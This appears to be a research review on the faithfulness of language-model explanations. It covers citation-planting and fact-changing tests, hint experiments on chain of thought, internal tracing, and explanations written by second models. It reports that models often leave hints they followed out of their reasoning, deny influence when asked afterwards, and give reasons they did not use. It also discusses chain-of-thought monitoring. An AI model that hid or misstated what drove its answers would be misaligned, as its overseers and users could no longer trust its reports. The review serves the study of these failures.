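The researchers ran each question twice. In one run, the model received a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it received a fact of the same form about something else. The researchers instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. After the answer, the model could either open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket.

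They then used activation patching. As a model processes text, it computes sets of numbers, called activations, at each word and in each of its layers. The researchers copied some of these from one run into the other and measured how far the preference for a citation moved:

Score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the preference for the bracket when the model is given the relevant document, "corrupted" is the preference when it is given the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the preference after copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means they had no effect.

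The word "Uganda" appears in both the relevant document and the question. Although the question is the same in both runs, swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The researchers infer that the model marks a name in the question if the name already appeared in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites.

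No single component controls whether the model cites a source. Disrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one component typically brought back only 10–30%. Citing seems to require several conditions at once, so a citation is easier to prevent than to cause.

The activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the most influential, as they should have been if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. When the researchers strengthened the relevant components by a factor of 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Weakening components to 0.6 of normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a partly separate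 process that relies on shallow cues.

This could explain why planted names attract citations, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tested one small model on short factual questions, with one document at a time. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was usually enough to do the task well. A harder test would use documents that mention Uganda without naming its capital, to see whether the model checks more than the name. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap.

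The researchers also tried the same adjustments on 6,808 harder questions that each need several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the components have some influence on these questions too. But the model almost always failed at the task, so this result is weak evidence about models that can do it.

### Changing the fact in the documents

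The planting tests measure whether the citation changes, but in *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measure whether the answer does. They find a number, often a date, that appears in both the documents and the model's answer. They replace it with a false one throughout the documents and ask the question again. The model relied on the documents if it gives the false number, and on memory if it repeats the original.

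For example, after the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the documents, a model wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967. That answer is wrong, but it came from the documents. When they changed 1977 to 1952 throughout the documents about *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three documents, none of which can have been the source of that date.

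Across six open models, the share of answers that came from memory rather than the documents ranged from 1.2% (6 of 498) for the smallest model to 15.7% (70 of 446) for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that van Dort and Heuss studied. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the documents, so a citation does not indicate that the model used the documents.

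Most of the answers came from the documents, even when the model didn't need them. Qwen2.5-7B, which Khan and Bhuyan also tested, could have given 220 of the answers without any documents, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the edited text. A model that can name Berlin as the capital of Germany without documents may still have taken "Berlin" from the page it cites.

Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 8.2% of cases here, and its citations followed planted words in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. The two figures measure different failures, since a model that takes its answer from a document rather than from memory can still cite a different document.

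In an early version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the documents but not the titles. A model could therefore read "2016 Summer Olympics" in a title and give the right year, and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. Correcting this error cut Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of answering from memory from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The result also depends on how believable the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Answering from memory is arguably the right behavior when the date in the document is absurd. And because the test creates a conflict between the documents and the model's memory, it cannot show which of them the model relies on when they agree, as they usually do.

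Abbas and colleagues also tried an automatic checker that judges whether a text supports a claim. It was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the documents. They argue that no check of this kind can work, because a model that answers from memory cites a document that agrees with its answer. That is convincing for ordinary documents. But in their experiment the cited documents contradicted the answers from memory, so the poor result is partly due to a weak checker, and a better one should have caught many of these answers.

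### Removing or hiding documents

A third approach is to remove documents. In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the right two documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. A single case can't show how common this is, and is hard to interpret because a cited document can look unimportant if another one contains the same fact.

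In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on three open models that also accept images, audio and video. They hid parts of the input and measured how much less likely the model's own answer became. They compared hiding the parts the model cited with hiding the same number of parts chosen by their own method, which traces which parts the model attended to while writing.

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the parts that the tracing method chose did 3.1 times as much damage on audio as hiding the cited parts, and 1.7 times as much on documents. There was no clear difference on video. Some citations were plainly empty, since 32 of the 120 answers about audio that cited a time span repeated the example from the instructions.

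Other results were more favorable to citations. Hiding the passages and images that the model cited damaged its answers more than hiding random ones. For single sentences in answers about documents, the damage was nearly as great as from hiding the sources chosen by the tracing method (0.349 against 0.376 on the researchers' scale). With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, hiding the cited sources did more damage than hiding those chosen by the tracing method. How far a citation reflects what the model used seems to depend on the model and the type of source.

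### Current frontier models

No one appears to have published planting or fact-changing tests of citations from the most capable current models. Both tests are technically possible because they require only the ability to supply documents and read the answers, which companies already sell. But the results may be harder to interpret. Abbas and colleagues found that in about a quarter of cases, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reported the false number in the documents, gave the one it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models in the study almost never did this. More capable models might well recognize planted text too, and behave differently because of it.

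The studies that do cover leading models mostly measure whether a source supports the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych found that when GPT-5.2 answered correctly, it cited 87–100% of the necessary evidence, depending on the dataset. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores research agents on whether the pages they cite support their claims. The names of these measures can be confusing. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a "Citation Faithfulness" score of only 0.417, but this measures how well the cited text supports the answer, not whether it influenced the model.

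The closest test of influence in leading models concerns suggestions from users. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5, questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer in at most one of the four reruns, and as having made no difference if it did so in at least three.

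Nine of the eleven models credited only 1–31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of them, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71% and 65% respectively, so its statements revealed little about whether a suggestion had influenced its answer.

These results may not carry over to documents. A model might be less likely to report that it deferred to a user than that it relied on a web page. When Zhou and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3-8B, on passages that argued for a wrong answer, it tended to make the opposite mistake, crediting the passage even when the passage had made no difference to its answer.

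## Tests of the reasoning a model states for itself

Many applications build their explanations from the model's step-by-step chain of thought. They quote it, trim it or have another model summarize it, so any fault in that text carries over into the explanation. If the insurance model's chain of thought never mentions the customer's two earlier claims, an accurate summary won't mention them either.

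A model's answer may already be settled when it starts writing its chain of thought. The chain of thought still seems more trustworthy than a clause from a later search, because the same model writes it before giving the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test for whether the answer was already settled, in which researchers cut the text off after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same from the second sentence of ten onward, the last eight probably made no difference to it. This test can show that some of the reasoning was unnecessary, but not that it left out the real cause. To detect an omission, researchers plant a cause so that they know in advance what the reasoning should mention.

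### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that position even when it was wrong. The models wrote detailed reasons for their choices but never mentioned the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

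Later experiments mostly use explicit hints, and follow these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example D.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The result is the number of cases that mention the hint divided by the number in which the answer changed. The third step matters because a model that ignored the hint has no reason to mention it. This step is imperfect because a model's answers can vary between runs, and some will be C by chance.

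### Two models from early 2025

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the experiment on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had "gained unauthorized access to the system", the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

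The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to be brief. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. One model, given a question about what increases cancer risk and a hint at the wrong answer, "fish", wrote a long argument for fish.

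Anthropic points out that these were multiple-choice quizzes, which the models could answer without writing out any reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down the information it is using.

### What counts as mentioning the hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably mention the hint more often.

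The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the new definition of a mention was broader.

The definition of faithfulness alone can make a large difference to the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three checks to the same 10,276 cases. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found a mention of the hint in 74.4%. When three language models also voted on the cases without such a phrase, the figure rose to 82.6%. In the third check, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it, which gave a figure of 69.7%.

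| Hint | Phrases plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags on the question list C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed C | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the argument did not rest on the professor's opinion. The choice of check also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first on the looser check, with 98.9%, and seventh on the stricter one, with 68.3%.

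DeepSeek-R1 now has published rates of 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%. The 59% comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), which found that reasoning models mention hints much more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues report a rate of only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Comparisons within a study like this one are more informative than comparisons between studies.

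The better definition depends on who reads the text. A passing mention of the earlier claims would help an insurance employee who searches the reasoning for any sign of an irrelevant factor. But a customer who reads that the record shows two earlier claims, and then reads three paragraphs on a gradual leak, would still prepare the wrong appeal.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

A reasoning model produces two texts, the chain of thought and the answer, and many applications show users only the answer. Young searched both for keywords related to the hint and found them, on average across the 12 models, in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest gap, with 99.3% and 79.9%.

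In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young sorted 10,506 cases from the same experiment by where the keywords appeared. Some of these cases came from a sixth hint that reordered the options.

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

How often the keywords appeared only in the chain of thought depended on the hint. This happened in 72.2% of cases when the hint referred to the model's own earlier answer, and in 38.7% with the professor hint, where most answers mentioned the professor.

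Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have acknowledged in their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that some answers left out the hint because they gave few reasons of any kind, since the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer. The keyword lists also include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long. A fairer comparison would require each answer to include a full explanation. The outcome for users is much the same either way, because the text they see doesn't mention the hint.

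### Asking the model afterwards

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions that contained hints. In 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time when they answered the question. When asked directly afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta calls the failure to mention the hints deliberate omission.

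The 20.7% can't be compared with the rates above, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one such trial, a tag gave "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct meaning and did not mention the tag until asked. Its explanation may have been entirely faithful, since the tag did not produce the answer.

The 99.4% is also weak evidence, because the follow-up question brought up hints and Mehta acknowledges that models may have agreed for that reason. In the main experiment, Mehta lists 382 trials in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it. In 317 of them, the model gave a negative reply to the follow-up question. That many denials are consistent with a 99.4% confirmation rate only if in most of them the model said that it had noticed the hint but that the hint had not influenced it.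 A user who asks an assistant the same question could easily get the same false reassurance.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers and checked whether the reasoning changed to suit a preferred answer.

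In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. By the same reasoning, Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those 126 runs, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. A user who saw only that answer might find the argument odd, but would not know that the model had not used it when the question was reversed.

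The researchers tested 4,834 pairs, with 10 answers to each question. They flagged a pair only if all of the following were true:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned toward yes or toward no on that whole group of similar questions.
- The question it got wrong more often was one where the lean pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs flagged. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

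The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could produce contradictions even if the model has no preferred answer. The researchers acknowledge this, but they found that the lean was partly present in the models' internal signals before the reasoning began. They also collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

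The test catches only contradictions, so these rates do not estimate how often reasoning is unfaithful. For example, an insurance model that refused every customer with two earlier claims because of those claims, but gave a gradual leak as the reason each time, would never contradict itself.

### How a model adds two numbers

Another approach is to trace what happens inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its examples, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes, is how the model adds 36 and 59.

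The researchers found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum's rough size, and the other worked out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

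The explanation is useful to a child who wants to learn addition, because the school method is correct. It is still unfaithful, because the researchers found the model using a different method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models also use a method unlike the one taught in schools. Those models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix.

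In this example, the model gave its explanation after the answer, so it is not a test of chain of thought in the usual sense. Anthropic also traced some written reasoning, with mixed results. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its stated steps matched the internal ones. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

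Tracing is too slow for a company to run on every refusal letter. Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours of human work to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, and that even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone verifies it by other means. They want its steps to affect the answer, the answer to depend on those steps rather than on something unstated, and the text to include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They also want the reasoning to be valid, but this requirement is less strict.

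They argue that many researchers ignore the problem. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 217 relied on it as a true account of the model's workings. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in August 2025 that chain of thought can be highly informative despite being unfaithful. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue. The main result, reported in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), was that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it.

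The two positions are largely compatible. METR's monitor searches the chain of thought for signs that a model is using a clue, and Barez and colleagues also recommend using chain of thought for monitoring. They object to treating it as the reason for a particular decision. METR's result also applies only to clues that take some reasoning to use. An insurance model can get from "two earlier claims" to "refuse" without writing anything down, so its stated reasoning could easily omit the claims.

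*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to the hint experiments. It argues that a chain of thought has to compress what happened inside the model, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In many of its settings, replacing such a chain of thought with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so in those cases the text had contributed to the answer.

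They also sampled many responses to each question and measured how likely it was that at least one of *k* would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over questions

Here *n* is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With the professor hint and 16 samples, the small model Gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9, while two other models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint took the form of data tags or black squares beside an option.

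The high figure overstates how often a user would learn about the hint. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 independent responses mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. An application normally shows one response, so a user would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the text false. But an incomplete explanation can be faithful only if it includes the critical point, which in these experiments was the hint, because it changed the answer.

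### Hint tests on newer models

Hint experiments work only on models that follow hints. Anthropic has reported that its newer models follow them much less, and that it therefore no longer has a good test of whether their reasoning is faithful. However, newer Claude models still switch to hinted answers, especially when the hint is correct. Other recent models also follow hints. In one of Mehta's experiments, from December 2025, models chose a wrong answer in 45.5% of trials when the question included a statement that a usually correct user believed that answer.

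The choice of hints may also make the results look too favorable. Most experiments use wrong hints, and Claude models are more likely to mention a wrong hint they followed than a correct one. In ordinary use, the suggestions and documents a model receives are often correct.

Outside researchers face a bigger obstacle with the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, because they can read only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, they cannot tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out.

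### What the final answer leaves out

An application that shows only the reasons in the final answer can leave out information that the model wrote in its chain of thought. In Young's data, 9,222 chains of thought contained a keyword related to the hint, but 63% of the answers that followed them contained none.

Suppose the insurance model's chain of thought includes the line "two claims in three years, so likely high risk", but its answer mentions only that the leak appears gradual. Unless the application keeps the chain of thought, the employee who reviews refusals has no sign that the earlier claims played a part, and so no reason to ask whether they should have. In the 11.8% of cases where neither the chain of thought nor the answer contained a keyword, reading both would probably not have helped.

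## Tests of explanations written by a second model

What the second model receives limits how faithful its explanation can be. Developers may give it only the question and the answer, or the first model's chain of thought to summarize, or a table of feature attributions to turn into prose.

### Predicting a model's other answers

A faithful explanation should help readers guess how the model will answer similar questions. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, a reader can expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test of simulatability:

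1. A model answers a question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another person in the same dataset who differs in no more than two details.
3. A second model, the predictor, reads the first question and answer and guesses what the first model will say about the other person.
4. The predictor also makes a guess with the explanation in front of it.
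5. The first model answers the question about the other person, and the researchers check both guesses.

They measure the benefit of the explanation as normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors guess correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33, so the explanations reduced errors by a third. Dividing by the original error rate makes different models comparable, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 percentage points. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanations made the guesses worse. The gain is a net figure, so in 100 guesses the explanations might have corrected 15 errors and caused 5 new ones.

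This test also works on newer models because, unlike hint experiments, it doesn't need a model that follows hints. Mayne and colleagues ran it on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets covering three diseases, income, bank marketing, employees who might quit, and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results from five predictor models.

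Every model's explanations helped, eliminating between 11.0% and 36.5% of wrong guesses. This corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 more correct guesses in every 100. Even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors in place. The reduction also depended on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Some of the remaining errors come from randomness in the model's answers rather than from the explanations, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

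### Reasons from a model that did not make the decision

These gains might not be evidence of self-knowledge in the models, because a sensible medical argument from any source could help a predictor. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They included the top three models from each family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
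|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside explanations gave 88–95% as much benefit. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, a 4.3-point advantage means only about 1.3 more correct guesses in 100.

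The small gap makes sense if these models use similar criteria to assess people. Most would probably treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease, so one model's explanation will often fit another model's prediction. In Nisbett and Wilson's job application study, outsiders likewise did about as well as the raters at identifying what had influenced the ratings.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-knowledge that an outside model lacks. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also had an advantage. Another possible explanation is that a model that generally gives a lot of weight to age, for example, also tends to write about age. Its explanations would then help predictors even if it had no access to how it reached a particular answer.

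Outside explanations also had advantages in this comparison that they would lack in many applications. Each outside model had given the same answer itself, whereas an application's rationale writer may have to defend a decision it would not have made. The outside models also saw every detail of the case, unlike the rationale writer in the insurance example. Someone who read that writer's paragraph about the swollen cabinet would expect the model to refuse any customer with the same photographs, and would be wrong about customers with no earlier claims.

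### Explanations that misled every predictor

Averages can hide harmful explanations. Mayne and colleagues called a self-explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to guess wrong. The rate was 15.1% for the small model Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest they reported.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to continue again.

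Hidden bias, which this example suggests, was not the general pattern. In the income data, highly misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation was changed, but not when their race, sex or age was. For breast cancer, such explanations were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant details.

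All of these questions had two possible answers, and the predictors were language models, not people. The questions were also ordinary, and for such questions a plausible reason is often the real one. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that decide for odd or improper reasons, such as the one that refused Dana because of her postcode. A regulator would most want to know about such reasons, but an outside explainer is less likely to guess them than ordinary ones.

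### Working backwards from a correct answer

A second model can also get the content of an explanation wrong. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a 2026 conference paper, gave models a question with its correct answer and asked them to explain why the answer was correct. The questions, such as whether two film directors had the same nationality, required several facts to answer. The researchers compared each explanation with reference reasoning for the same question.

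The rationales often did not match the reference, even when the model could answer the question correctly by itself. They left out key facts, followed faulty steps or added irrelevant ones. Giving the models supporting evidence helped a lot on one set of questions, but it helped less, and less consistently, on the other.

Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations help predict a model's answers, while this study measured whether the reasoning is correct. A rationale written by a second model could fail both tests. For example, the insurance customer could read an explanation that is wrong about how leaks damage wood and also has nothing to do with the refusal.

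### What a reasoning summary can leave out

A second model that receives the chain of thought can report causes that it would never have guessed otherwise. Its summary can also be more faithful than the reasons in the first model's own answer. Young describes a medical question on which DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint. DeepSeek-R1's answer gave a medical argument for the hinted option that did not appear in its chain of thought. An accurate summary of the chain of thought would have left that argument out.

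OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold their models' raw reasoning, so users can't compare a summary with the original. OpenAI provides a summary only if the developer requests one, and it comes from one of several "summarizers" that differ in how much detail they give. Anthropic says that summarizing prevents misuse, and warns that some of its models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

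Users can easily mistake the summaries for the model's own reasoning. In OpenAI's sample, a model answers a question about the capital of France with only "The capital of France is Paris." The summary is written in the first person. It begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question" and later mentions the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known.

Anthropic says that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, but the idea that decided the answer may take up very little of the text. If the insurance model mentioned the earlier claims in one line and then wrote three pages about the leak, a summarizer could reasonably treat the leak as the key idea. The model that did the reasoning can't correct the mistake, because Anthropic does not send it the summary.

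There is little public evidence on how often explanations written by a second model mislead users. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, compared some summaries with the hidden reasoning and found the reasoning more detailed. Summaries are expected to leave out details, and the comparison does not show whether the missing ones mattered.

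Any omission by the summarizer adds to the omissions in the chain of thought. If a summarizer kept four out of five mentions of a hint in Young's experiment, the rate of mentions would fall from 69.7% to 56%.

Researchers could measure the real figure by running a hint experiment on open-weight models and having another model summarize the reasoning. They could then tell which of the two models had left out the hint. The result might not apply to the companies' own summarizers, so the best evidence would have to come from the companies, which have both the original reasoning and the summaries.

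### Turning scores into prose

Developers can also have the second model describe feature attributions, such as SHAP scores. SHAP takes the difference between the first model's prediction for a case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. Inputs with positive scores pushed the prediction up, and those with negative scores pushed it down.

A table of SHAP scores is hard for most people to use. In a test of *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, raw SHAP scores received 0.27 for how much sense they made, while prose versions received 0.79. The prose covered inputs that accounted for 94% of the SHAP weight.

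However, the prose can misstate the scores. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, trained models on five datasets, including exam results, credit ratings and strokes. They took 100 predictions, gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3, the SHAP table for each, and asked it to describe the four inputs with the largest scores. They then checked the rank, direction of effect and value it gave for each input.

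They found at least one mistake in 31 of the 100 texts. By their accuracy figures, about 17 of the 400 directions and 4 of the 400 values were wrong. Errors in rank were more common, partly because swapping two inputs counts as two errors. One text about a student had all three kinds of mistake. It gave the wrong figure for how often the student went out, described weekend drinking as helping the student's chances when the score was negative, and put two factors in the wrong order.

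He and Martens ran the experiment four times and deliberately kept the worst run to leave room for improvement, so the 31% is not a typical error rate. The kinds of error are more informative. In one case, according to the SHAP table, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing. The language model wrote that the lack of support had lowered the chance, which fits common sense but contradicts the table. A faithful explanation would have shown the reader that the prediction rested partly on something odd.

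Attempts to improve the writing could make the explanations less accurate. He and Martens had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the texts using feedback on their accuracy. After two rounds, the number of texts with reported errors had fallen from 30 (the automatic checker had earlier counted 31) to 3. When they used a more elaborate design that included an editor for clarity and flow, 28 texts still had errors. The editor sometimes recommended grouping similar factors, which changed their order, or reversing an effect to agree with common sense.

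### Newer models make fewer mistakes

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, got much better results when two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, explained predictions about diabetes and strokes. With a simple prompt and no revision, the explanations gave the direction correctly at least 99.5% of the time and the rank at least 99.7% of the time, according to a checker that used a language model.

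The results also depend on the checker. Musicco and colleagues also used fixed rules that searched for phrases such as "raises" and "positive contribution". For texts from Explingo, an earlier system that writes about 40 words per case, the rules confirmed the direction 7.5% of the time, while the language model confirmed it 99.9% of the time. The rules probably missed directions that the texts expressed in other words. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites evidence that language models are worse at verifying numbers than at judging general qualities.

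Accuracy fell when the researchers' own system wrote for patients. The system intentionally left out the values and moved factors that patients can change, such as body mass index, ahead of those they can't, such as age. Changeable factors moved up an average of 0.62 places. The rank was correct 79% of the time and the direction 70% of the time, compared with 99% and 100% in the versions for clinicians. The direction errors may include effects that the text did not state clearly, as well as ones it reversed.

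A good argument for this reordering is that patients may care most about what they can do. But a patient who sees body mass index listed first could assume it mattered most to the prediction, when in fact age did. The application could avoid this by labeling the list "factors you can change" instead of presenting it as the reasons for the prediction.

The layout of an explanation can mislead even when the factors are in the right order. In one draft for a patient, the system listed all the top factors under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, but two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had lowered the predicted risk in that case. A second language model, which served as the system's internal reviewer, flagged the mistake for revision.

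### When a contribution becomes a cause

A SHAP score measures how much an input changed a model's prediction, but it is easily misstated in prose as a claim about the world. For example, "Your weight raised the model's estimate of your stroke risk" can become "Your weight is raising your risk of a stroke", a medical claim that the score can't support, even if it is true. Musicco and colleagues list this confusion among the main dangers of such texts, and instruct their reviewer to reject claims about causes of disease.

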